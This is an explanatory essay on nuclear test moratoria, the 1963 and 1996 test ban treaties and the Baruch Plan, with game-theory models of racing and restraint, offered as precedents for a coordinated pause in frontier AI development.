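# Nuclear and Biological Restraint as Precedents for a Coordinated Pause in AI Development

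## What collective restraint requires

Since 1945 governments and scientists have several times agreed to hold back from building, testing or studying something they judged too dangerous to pursue freely. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a treaty. Most states have since renounced nuclear and biological weapons by treaty, and biologists have more than once paused their own experiments. This restraint lasted for decades in some cases but broke down within a few years in others. The record is the closest available evidence on whether rivals can stop together, and it has drawn new interest since 2023, when AI researchers began to call publicly for a pause in developing the most capable AI systems.

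A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt to an activity, usually voluntary and often without a treaty. It binds a state politically but not legally, the state can revoke it at any time, and it seldom comes with any means of checking compliance, as Simon Cleobury notes in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (2024), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Other states would notice a nuclear explosion that broke a testing moratorium, but not secret preparations for one.

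In arms control, rivals agree to limit the weapons they hold, test or deploy, so each side gives something up. Nonproliferation keeps a weapon from spreading to actors that do not have it, while those that already have it may keep it. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) uses "arms control" for both, but the bargains differ enough to deserve separate names.

Training a model means adjusting its internal parameters using a vast body of data until it performs well. Frontier AI training produces the most capable models currently possible. It uses thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and only a handful of companies or state projects, called frontier developers, can manage it. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, often counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a chip performs. Recursive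 self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own successors, so that each generation speeds up the next. If that happens, a small lead could become a large one, which is why the speed of AI progress matters to any pause.

### Why rivals race when both would rather not

Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to pause or race. The numbers below are their payoffs, with the row player's listed first.

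| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player scores one point more by racing than by pausing, whatever the rival does. Racing scores 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and score 1 each, when they could have scored 3 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. It can happen even if neither player is malicious or wrong about the danger.

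A penalty can change the result. If the other side may detect cheating and impose a penalty, the expected value of racing alone is 4 minus the probability of detection times the penalty. Once that product exceeds 1, cheating is worse than mutual restraint. A penalty of 5 is enough if the chance of detection is above 20 percent, while a penalty of 2 requires a chance above 50 percent.

Repetition can also sustain restraint. A side that cheats gains 1 point once, then loses 2 in every later round as mutual restraint gives way to mutual racing. Jervis's classic *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) recommends breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before it risks much. This remedy fails if one defection can settle the contest, because later rounds would then not matter.

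If the other payoffs stay the same but racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the prize is dangerous to whoever wins it, each side does best when both pause, so neither gains by cheating on a partner who is pausing. But pausing alone still yields 0, so a player who expects the rival to race will race too. This is an assurance problem. Jervis takes his version from Rousseau's Stag Hunt, in which the hunters will all eat venison if they all stay at their posts, but any one of them may run off after a rabbit and leave the rest hungry. With these payoffs, a player should pause only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to pause.

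That cut-off depends on how much a side loses if it pauses and its rival does not. If pausing alone yielded 0.5 instead of 0, a one-in-three chance that the rival would pause would be enough. Jervis thought fear of being cheated did more than anything else to drive states into arms races, and his example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed such a lead made catastrophe all but certain. This disagreement about how much harm a Soviet lead would do was enough to divide them over whether to wait.

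Scholars disagree about which of the two games describes AI. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that it is an assurance game. They reason that states would race to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all economically valuable tasks) only if they expected it to bring a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would also make war between the great powers more likely and loss of control more catastrophic, so both sides should prefer that nobody build it. Even by their own numbers, however, restraint is fragile. A government will build the system if it sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build one if it abstains, and considers the two outcomes equally bad.

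*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would race to develop AI and when they would pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its system, which harms both sides. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes the whole prize, and there is little technological uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that both race when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, the states face the assurance problem, in which a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable.

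The exact figures deserve little weight. The 15 percent is a loose reading of expert surveys, and in the model each state moves only once and none has to prove that it has paused. Two of the seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The structure is more useful than the numbers because it ties the choice of game to how bad governments believe the danger is, and those beliefs can change.

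*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that theorists should study how parties enforce agreements when no government stands above them. This criticism is fair, because the payoffs explain why restraint is hard, but we have to examine a particular agreement's terms to learn why it held or failed.

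### Questions to ask of every case

Collective restraint requires a clear rule about what is forbidden. Lamberth and Scharre find that states at war have generally kept complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A rule that someone can break by accident is weaker still. Germany and Britain began the Second World War avoiding bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed.

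Parties to a collective restraint need to agree on what triggers it and what ends it. A pause may end on a fixed date, when scientists report that the work is safe, or when one party withdraws. The drawback of a fixed date is that everyone can spend the pause preparing for the restart.

Verification means gathering evidence and using it to judge whether a party is keeping its commitments. States may rely on their own spies and satellites, admit inspectors, or go without any formal check, as the parties to the ban on anti-personnel landmines do.

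Often the only penalty for a violation is that the other side stops complying too. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a breach of the laws of war by one side almost always led to breaches by the other. In the example, the cheat's payoff falls from 3 to 1, which deters only those who expect to be around for the later rounds.

Governments have widely condemned chemical weapons, yet the nuclear powers have kept their nuclear weapons, which are far more terrible. Lamberth and Scharre attribute this difference to usefulness, arguing that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. If they are right, AI's usefulness would make it harder to restrain.

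### Catching a violator in time

For a limit to hold, inspectors must detect a violation and governments must respond within the breakout time, which is the time between the start of a violation and a decisive result, such as having enough material for one bomb. Suppose inspectors need two months to notice a violation and governments need four more to respond effectively. The limit then holds against a violator who needs a year, but not against one who needs five months, even if the inspectors detect every violation.

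Battleships met this condition easily. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that a capital ship took years to build, usually in the open, so rivals had plenty of time to notice one and react. AI training may leave rivals much less time. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, observes that monitors get no warning if they discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished the model and copied it.

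In Coe and Vaynman's model, perfect monitoring makes an agreement worth having even if a violator arms quickly and the other side responds slowly, because the violator would have armed just as fast without an agreement. For a mutual pause, that reasoning assumes that the honest party can restart as soon as it learns of the violation, which a developer cannot do if it has broken up its research teams and sold its chips.

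### The access that proves compliance also exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman think arms control is rare partly because inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation, but they think it cannot be the whole story, since a state could otherwise prove its good faith by opening its territory to inspection.

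In their model, one state can arm in secret, at a cost and with some chance of success in each period, and the other has some probability of detecting it. Opening up to monitors raises that probability, but it also raises what the monitoring state could gain by attacking or by arming itself. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, and the states reach no agreement. If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the states in the model would always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat.

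The 1920s and 1930s are a good test because the same powers tried to limit several kinds of weapon at once. They limited large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties without inspections, since spies and newspapers could follow the construction. But countries could quickly enlarge their armies with conscripts and switch aircraft factories from civilian to military production, so only close inspection of armies and air forces would have satisfied France. Britain refused it. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", since inspectors would have shown the French how little Britain's promise to defend them was worth.

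Iraq in the 1990s is the harsher case. To confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes, inspectors needed access to his palaces and to the security office that had hidden them. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and American officials took this as evidence of weapons that Iraq no longer had.

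Coe and Vaynman infer states' motives from archives, and because the Soviet archival record is limited, their account of the Cold War relies more on American sources. Their interwar evidence is harder to dismiss. They also suggest three things that might ease the problem: a third party that reports only whether a state is complying, better sensors for monitoring from outside, and more open societies. The third party works only if both sides trust it, and the CIA had reportedly infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq.

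### A missile silo and a fermenter

Some technologies make this trade-off much worse than others. The technology behind almost every weapon is dual use to some degree, meaning that it also has peaceful applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that this label hides two separate properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outside observer can tell the forbidden use of a technology from the permitted one. It depends on what the technology looks like, how makers develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely armed forces and civilian industry use the technology. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and their inspections expose more secrets when integration is high.

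| | Few, specialised uses | Woven into armed forces or industry |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from about 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements with little or no inspection |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

A missile silo is large, fixed and used only to hold a missile. A fermenter, in Daley's illustration, may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. An inspector has to go inside and look closely, and the owner has good reasons to object even if the factory makes no weapons.

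The difficulty of telling a technology's military uses from its civilian ones can change over time. In 1962 American intelligence struggled to tell Soviet missiles from Soviet space rockets, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 it could do so easily, because the missiles had moved into silos while the space rockets had grown larger and stayed above ground.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the argument on 24 technologies, their attempt at a complete list of modern armaments. Five fell into the category least favourable to agreement, and the only agreement covering any of them was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system. Vaynman and Volpe sorted the technologies using their own judgement, and politics clearly mattered too. Still, the nuclear case shows that poor distinguishability alone need not prevent agreement.

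They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, the technology to be everywhere, and efforts at control to face "insurmountable challenges", so they recommend that states regulate behaviour rather than capabilities. But they tested their theory on a list that left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. It also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a pause on frontier training would cover civilian and military developers alike, and monitors would only have to distinguish very large training runs from other computing.

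Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military. A ban that broad would have been easier to check, but it would have meant doing without trucks. A general pause on frontier training would likewise give up civilian benefits to make cheating easier to see.

Monitoring AI training could still expose national secrets. Daley places a large training cluster somewhere between a missile silo and a fermenter. It is a physical installation that draws a great deal of power and depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain, but the same machines may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Monitors who tracked its use closely enough to detect a forbidden training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its computing power and which facilities its security services depend on.

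## The nuclear test pause of 1958 and the test ban treaties

From November 1958 to September 1961, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspectors. For most of that time, their only commitments were their own public statements. This is the closest nuclear precedent for the proposed pause in AI development. The three governments meant to use the time to negotiate a permanent ban. They agreed on a partial ban in 1963, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996 but is still not in force.

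### Why both sides wanted to stop

A test explosion shows whether a new weapon design works, so a government that stops testing gives up much of its ability to improve its weapons. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere. On 28 February 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Bravo, exploded in the Pacific with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons). Its designers had expected 8 megatons. Radioactive debris, or fallout, spread hundreds of miles and reached a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died.

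Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, follow the alarm that resulted through declassified American documents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the American bombs, denied that fallout harmed anyone, even as its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. (A US government study in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths.)

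President Dwight Eisenhower wanted to stop testing, partly for the sake of appearances. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council in 1954. But the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon believed that testing kept the United States ahead, and he was reluctant to overrule them. In March 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe gave him a better argument. It expected the United States to lead in nearly every weight class of weapon by the end of that year, so a ban would preserve that lead. State Department analysts thought Soviet leaders saw a ban as an easy way to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

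At the end of March 1958, the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced a unilateral halt to testing. This put pressure on Washington to respond. Eisenhower, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to ask scientists whether a ban could be verified. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT, about a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb) and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The experts did not settle who would staff the posts or who would decide when a suspicious tremor called for an inspection.

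The report encouraged Eisenhower, and on 22 August, the day after the experts finished, he offered to stop testing for one year if the other two governments did the same, with treaty talks to open in Geneva on 31 October. All three governments spent the ten weeks before that date rushing through more tests. The pause "brought no immediate shutdown of nuclear-weapons development", according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Tests Stop*, because the laboratories had fresh results from these tests to work on.

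### A pause that nobody had to keep

The United States and Britain made their pause in nuclear testing conditional on the Soviet Union setting off no explosion that Western instruments could detect. The Soviet Union set off two, on 1 and 3 November. Eisenhower declared that the United States was no longer bound by the pause but continued it anyway, and the Soviet tests stopped. If he had treated the first breach as final, the pause would have ended in its first week.

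In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt by two months, to 31 December. The Soviet Union replied that it would not resume testing until another country did. As Time noted, Washington then had to either take the blame for resuming first or let the pause continue. On 29 December Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice before it did. From then on the United States was committed only to giving notice, and the halt lasted another twenty months.

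Fear of blame largely explains this. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had asked his disarmament advisers whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower himself complained that the Atomic Energy Commission's position offered nothing but an endless arms race. Neither man was sure that the Soviet Union would ever sign a real agreement.

On 13 February 1960 France exploded its first nuclear weapon, in the Algerian desert. France had never promised not to test, but it was an ally of the United States and Britain, so Moscow could argue that the West was still testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had agreed among themselves to stop testing, but they had no way of dealing with a fourth country that was just becoming able to test.

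The talks came close to success that spring. The negotiators settled on a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, with a further moratorium to cover those. Their leaders, due to meet in Paris in May, still had to agree on how many inspections each country would accept and how long the moratorium would last. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of agreement in Paris disappeared.

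### September 1961

At the end of August 1961, two weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, citing the Berlin crisis. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, the White House called this reason a pretext and accused the Soviet government of wanting "to free its hand". The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September and carried out some 50 tests that autumn. The bomb it tested on 30 October had a yield of about 50 megatons, more than three times that of Bravo, and remains the largest ever exploded.

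President John F. Kennedy resumed underground testing in mid-September but put off atmospheric tests until the following spring. In 1961 and 1962 the two sides tested more than 200 weapons, nearly as many as the three powers had exploded in the atmosphere in the six years before the pause.

The Soviet Union must have prepared for its 50 nuclear tests while the pause was still in force, because that many tests could not be arranged at short notice. Andrei Sakharov, one of the designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his memoirs that Khrushchev told the weapons scientists in July 1961 that testing would resume in the autumn. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of his colleagues. By Sakharov's account, the order came at least seven weeks before the first explosion, but the account does not establish how long the laboratories had been preparing. They did not need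 to hide much, because the pause covered only explosions and weapon designers on both sides could keep designing bombs to test later.

In early 1962 a second Bethe panel reported that the Soviet Union was catching up, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*, and Kennedy said that any future agreement would need inspections for test preparations as well as for tests. In March he told the country that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

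The Soviet Union ended the pause openly, so the damage came from unequal readiness rather than from undetected tests. The Soviet Union could test at once, while the United States took more than seven months to resume atmospheric testing. The United States could tolerate that delay because it already had, in Bethe's words, weapons of "every type in every yield". A rival that could not tolerate such a delay would have had much more reason to fear the same pause.

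### Three inspections or seven

Negotiations continued after the tests of 1961, but verification remained an obstacle. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive particles that aircraft can collect far away. An underground explosion may leave nothing for outsiders to detect except a tremor, and a small one can look like an earthquake, so someone has to visit the site to find out which it was.

New data made underground explosions seem harder to distinguish from earthquakes than they were. After the United States conducted a series of underground tests in October 1958, the Air Force office that tracked foreign tests concluded from them that earthquakes resembling small explosions were far more common than the Geneva experts had thought. The Americans presented this finding to the Soviet delegation in January 1959. Dulles foresaw that Moscow would regard it as "a breach of faith", and Soviet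 negotiators did refuse to discuss it. They were right to challenge the numbers, because the Air Force had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that the mistake wasn't found for several years.

Edward Teller, who directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, raised a second difficulty. A country could explode a bomb inside a large underground cavity, where the air would absorb part of the shock and weaken the tremor. Physicists call this decoupling. Carson Mark, of the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, disputed that the method was practical.

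The governments then argued about how many suspicious tremors inspectors could visit each year. Washington first asked for 20, reasoning that this would sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies a total of about 100. The Soviet Union usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961 and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev was proposing three and Washington was asking for seven. Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six.

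Suppose that inspectors choose their sites at random from 100 tremors and always recognise a nuclear test when they visit one. The chance that they catch a cheat is then:

| Secret tests in a year | 3 inspections | 7 inspections | 20 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3% | 7% | 20% |
| Five | 14% | 31% | 68% |

Real inspectors would do better than this when they followed up intelligence reports, and worse when they failed to find the evidence. There were also fewer ambiguous tremors than Washington first believed. But no such correction sets a threshold that makes three inspections too few and seven enough, because more inspections catch more cheats, even beyond seven.

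In her history of the politics of nuclear verification, Nancy Gallagher argues that no instrument can determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Scientists can establish what a sensor misses and what an evasion would cost, but politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. Daley uses decoupling as an example of how politicians can also exploit that uncertainty. Decoupling was a real method, but its usefulness depended on the rock, the cost of digging the cavity and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that all these conditions would favor the cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of being caught.

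The American documents support Gallagher's argument. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles, was willing to accept an "imperfect" system because a reasonable chance of detection would discourage cheating, while conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted an ironclad one. Both sides had access to the same seismology. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, compared the risk of a ban that someone might evade with the risk of having no ban, and thought the second was greater. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who believed that American superiority depended on continued testing, would have had reason to oppose a ban even with perfect monitoring.

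The Soviet Union objected to more than the number of inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". British ministers had nearly the same fear about admitting inspectors between the wars. Khrushchev's complaints about spies also had a basis, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into a closed country.

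### What the 1963 treaty left out

The two sides agreed to ban only the tests they could monitor from outside each other's territory. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three powers signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. It allows underground tests and provides for no inspections. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 had made both leaders more eager to reach an agreement, and Khrushchev, who had rejected a partial ban until late in the spring of 1963, now accepted one. The Joint Chiefs dropped their opposition after Kennedy accepted their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

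The treaty did most of what the public had asked for. The three powers never tested in the atmosphere again, and the fallout from their tests largely ended. But the treaty did much less to slow the arms race, because all three kept testing underground. Burr and Montford conclude that it even helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

Kennedy had also hoped to stop the bomb from spreading, especially to China. He instructed his negotiator to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and carried out 22 more atmospheric tests by 1980. France carried out 50 in the South Pacific. Neither country signed the treaty, and both regarded it as superpower hypocrisy because the countries asking them to stop had already learned what they needed from atmospheric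 testing.

### A complete ban, still waiting to enter into force

In 1958, negotiators tried to agree on the science in one summer and the politics straight afterwards. Later they gave the science much longer. From 1976, a Group of Scientific Experts, made up of government seismologists from both blocs and neutral countries, met in Geneva to design a worldwide monitoring network and try out its parts. They worked for two decades, including years when no ban was in prospect, and the diplomats who wrote the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty built its verification system on their results. Daley takes this as evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, although he doubts that AI negotiators would have twenty years to do it.

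A second round of testing pauses prepared the way for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT). The Soviet Union declared a moratorium in 1990, and the United States carried out its last test in 1992. Treaty negotiations opened in January 1994. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that the talks came under strain when China and France announced that they needed a few more tests first. France ended its moratorium in 1995, tested until January 1996 and then stopped for good. China stopped that July. As in 1958, countries rushed to finish their tests before a halt, but this time a treaty followed. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly endorsed it by 158 votes to 3 in September 1996, as Daryl Kimball describes in the Arms Control Association's anniversary speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

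The treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The five powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) take this to ban any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. They may still run "subcritical" experiments, in which conventional explosives compress nuclear material without starting such a reaction.

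About 300 sensor stations monitor for violations. Some record tremors in the ground or sound waves in the sea and air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles. Burr and Montford report that by 2003, monitors could detect a test above one kiloton in any environment with high probability. In 1958, the experts had hoped to detect 90 percent of five-kiloton underground tests. The network detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the network's record, though a very small test that the sensors missed would not appear in that record.

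For such cases the treaty provides for on-site inspections at short notice, which Khrushchev and Kennedy could not agree on. But inspections can begin only once the treaty is in force, and that requires ratification by all 44 countries it names. Nine of those ratifications are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

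Even so, testing has nearly stopped. Since 1996, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan each carried out a short series in 1998, and North Korea last tested in 2017. Cleobury thinks the moratorium has grown stronger over time, because refraining from testing has become an international norm and a government that broke it would face worse political consequences than in the 1990s.

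That is probably part of the explanation, but a norm against testing is also easier for a government to keep when it has little left to learn from tests. The countries that gave up testing in the 1990s were the ones that had done the most. The United States carried out over half of the more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in history. Kimball considers further tests by the major powers militarily and technically unnecessary. The three countries that tested after 1996 had tested little or not at all before.

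### The position in late 2026

The halt is now under more strain than at any time since 1996. On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. It was therefore unclear whether Trump meant explosions, missile flights or something else, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not clarify this. In September 2026 Kimball said the administration had taken no active steps that year to resume explosive testing, though he believed the White House was still exploring how to do it.

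Russia has made its restraint conditional on that of the other signatories. Vladimir Putin said on 5 November 2025 that Russia had no plans to abandon its obligations under the treaty but would respond if the United States or another signatory carried out a full-scale test. The state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that the Foreign Ministry repeated this on 24 September 2026. Sputnik (2026), another state outlet, reported that the ministry's spokeswoman also called American preparations for testing a direct threat to the moratorium.

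If each side will test only after the other does, both can hold back indefinitely, as long as they agree on whether anyone has tested. They currently disagree. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020, and it has accused Russia of similar tests. In an October speech, the Arms Control Association's director said that nobody had independently confirmed these charges and that the seismic data on the Lop Nur event were inconclusive. Although he campaigns for the treaty, he concedes that the monitoring network could miss very small tests and may be unable to distinguish a small nuclear blast from a chemical one or an earthquake.

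This is the 1958 dispute at a much lower yield. Decoupling is also an issue again. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with the secret tests that the US government accuses China of conducting.

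In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the same agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China bring radiation detectors to one another's subcritical experiments to confirm that no chain reaction takes place. This remedy would not have to wait for the nine ratifications. Campaigners had proposed voluntary measures at the test sites as early as 2005, and some governments had called the idea premature.

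The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their joint statement, in which they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but did not mention testing. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable for the dialogue and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

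## Control of nuclear material, from the Baruch Plan to IAEA safeguards

A test ban makes it harder to improve nuclear weapons, but it cannot stop a country from building its first one. The United States had never tested the uranium design that it dropped on Hiroshima. Every nuclear bomb, however, requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Since 1946 governments have tried to use these materials as a chokepoint, a scarce input held by few suppliers through which an activity can be controlled.

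Natural uranium contains 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. Reactors produce plutonium as they run, and reprocessing plants separate it chemically from the spent fuel. A country that can make its own reactor fuel can therefore also make the material for a bomb.

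### An agency that would own the mines

In January 1946 the US State Department asked a committee how the world might control atomic energy. Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the committee, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led its technical advisers. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report as the most detailed American proposal of the period.

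The Acheson-Lilienthal Report argued that inspections alone would fail. If countries could legally run their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. The report proposed instead that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own the world's uranium and thorium and carry out every dangerous activity itself, from mining to the production of bomb material. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose.

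Countries could still run power reactors, using fuel that the authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it, though this later proved technically impossible. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries so that, if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their soil, no country would start far ahead of the others.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by the Atomic Archive, proposed that the United States hand over its knowledge and factories in stages and its bombs last. It set no date for the country to stop making bombs. The report conceded that its plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, but held that the monopoly was bound to end anyway.

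President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and changed it. His version returned mining and refining to private companies and called for a survey of Soviet uranium as a first step. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to bar permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing it. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates applauded his speech on 14 June 1946 and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

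Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. On 30 December the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, expected Gromyko to oppose it in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan went no further.

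Neither side paused its weapons work during the talks. The United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959.

### Who killed the plan?

Some contemporaries blamed Baruch for the plan's failure. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his fight over the veto was pointless, because the real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. Baruch also left himself little room to compromise by telling the American public that his position on the veto was essential. If his handling of the negotiations was the main problem, a better negotiator might have succeeded with the original plan.

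A bleaker account is that neither government wanted an agreement. After Hiroshima, Stalin committed himself fully to building a bomb, and Gromyko wrote forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely, though he may not have wanted an agreement. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had also given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium, and a joke told in Washington mocked Soviet manufacturing.

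Zaidi and Dafoe also point to obstacles that sincere negotiators would have faced. Any plan had to proceed in steps, and every order of steps favoured one side. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium deposits and the state of its research, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Inspections would also have revealed targets for bombing, which the Soviet Union had reason to fear because several American generals favoured a preventive war.

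Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several of these causes would each have been enough to make the plan fail. They warn that they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Even so, Baruch's conduct probably mattered least, because Stalin had made his choice about seven months before Truman appointed Baruch. The order of the steps looks like a more fundamental problem. In 1946 the United States had to give up a weapon and the Soviet Union had to give up the chance of getting one, and whichever went first would be exposed. In 1958 both had hydrogen bombs, and each could match the other's restraint by stopping its own tests.

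### The bargain of 1968

International ownership never came back as a serious proposal. From the 1950s the United States instead exported civilian reactors under its Atoms for Peace programme, and the ability to make bombs spread with them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. This worried Soviet leaders as much as American ones, and the two governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

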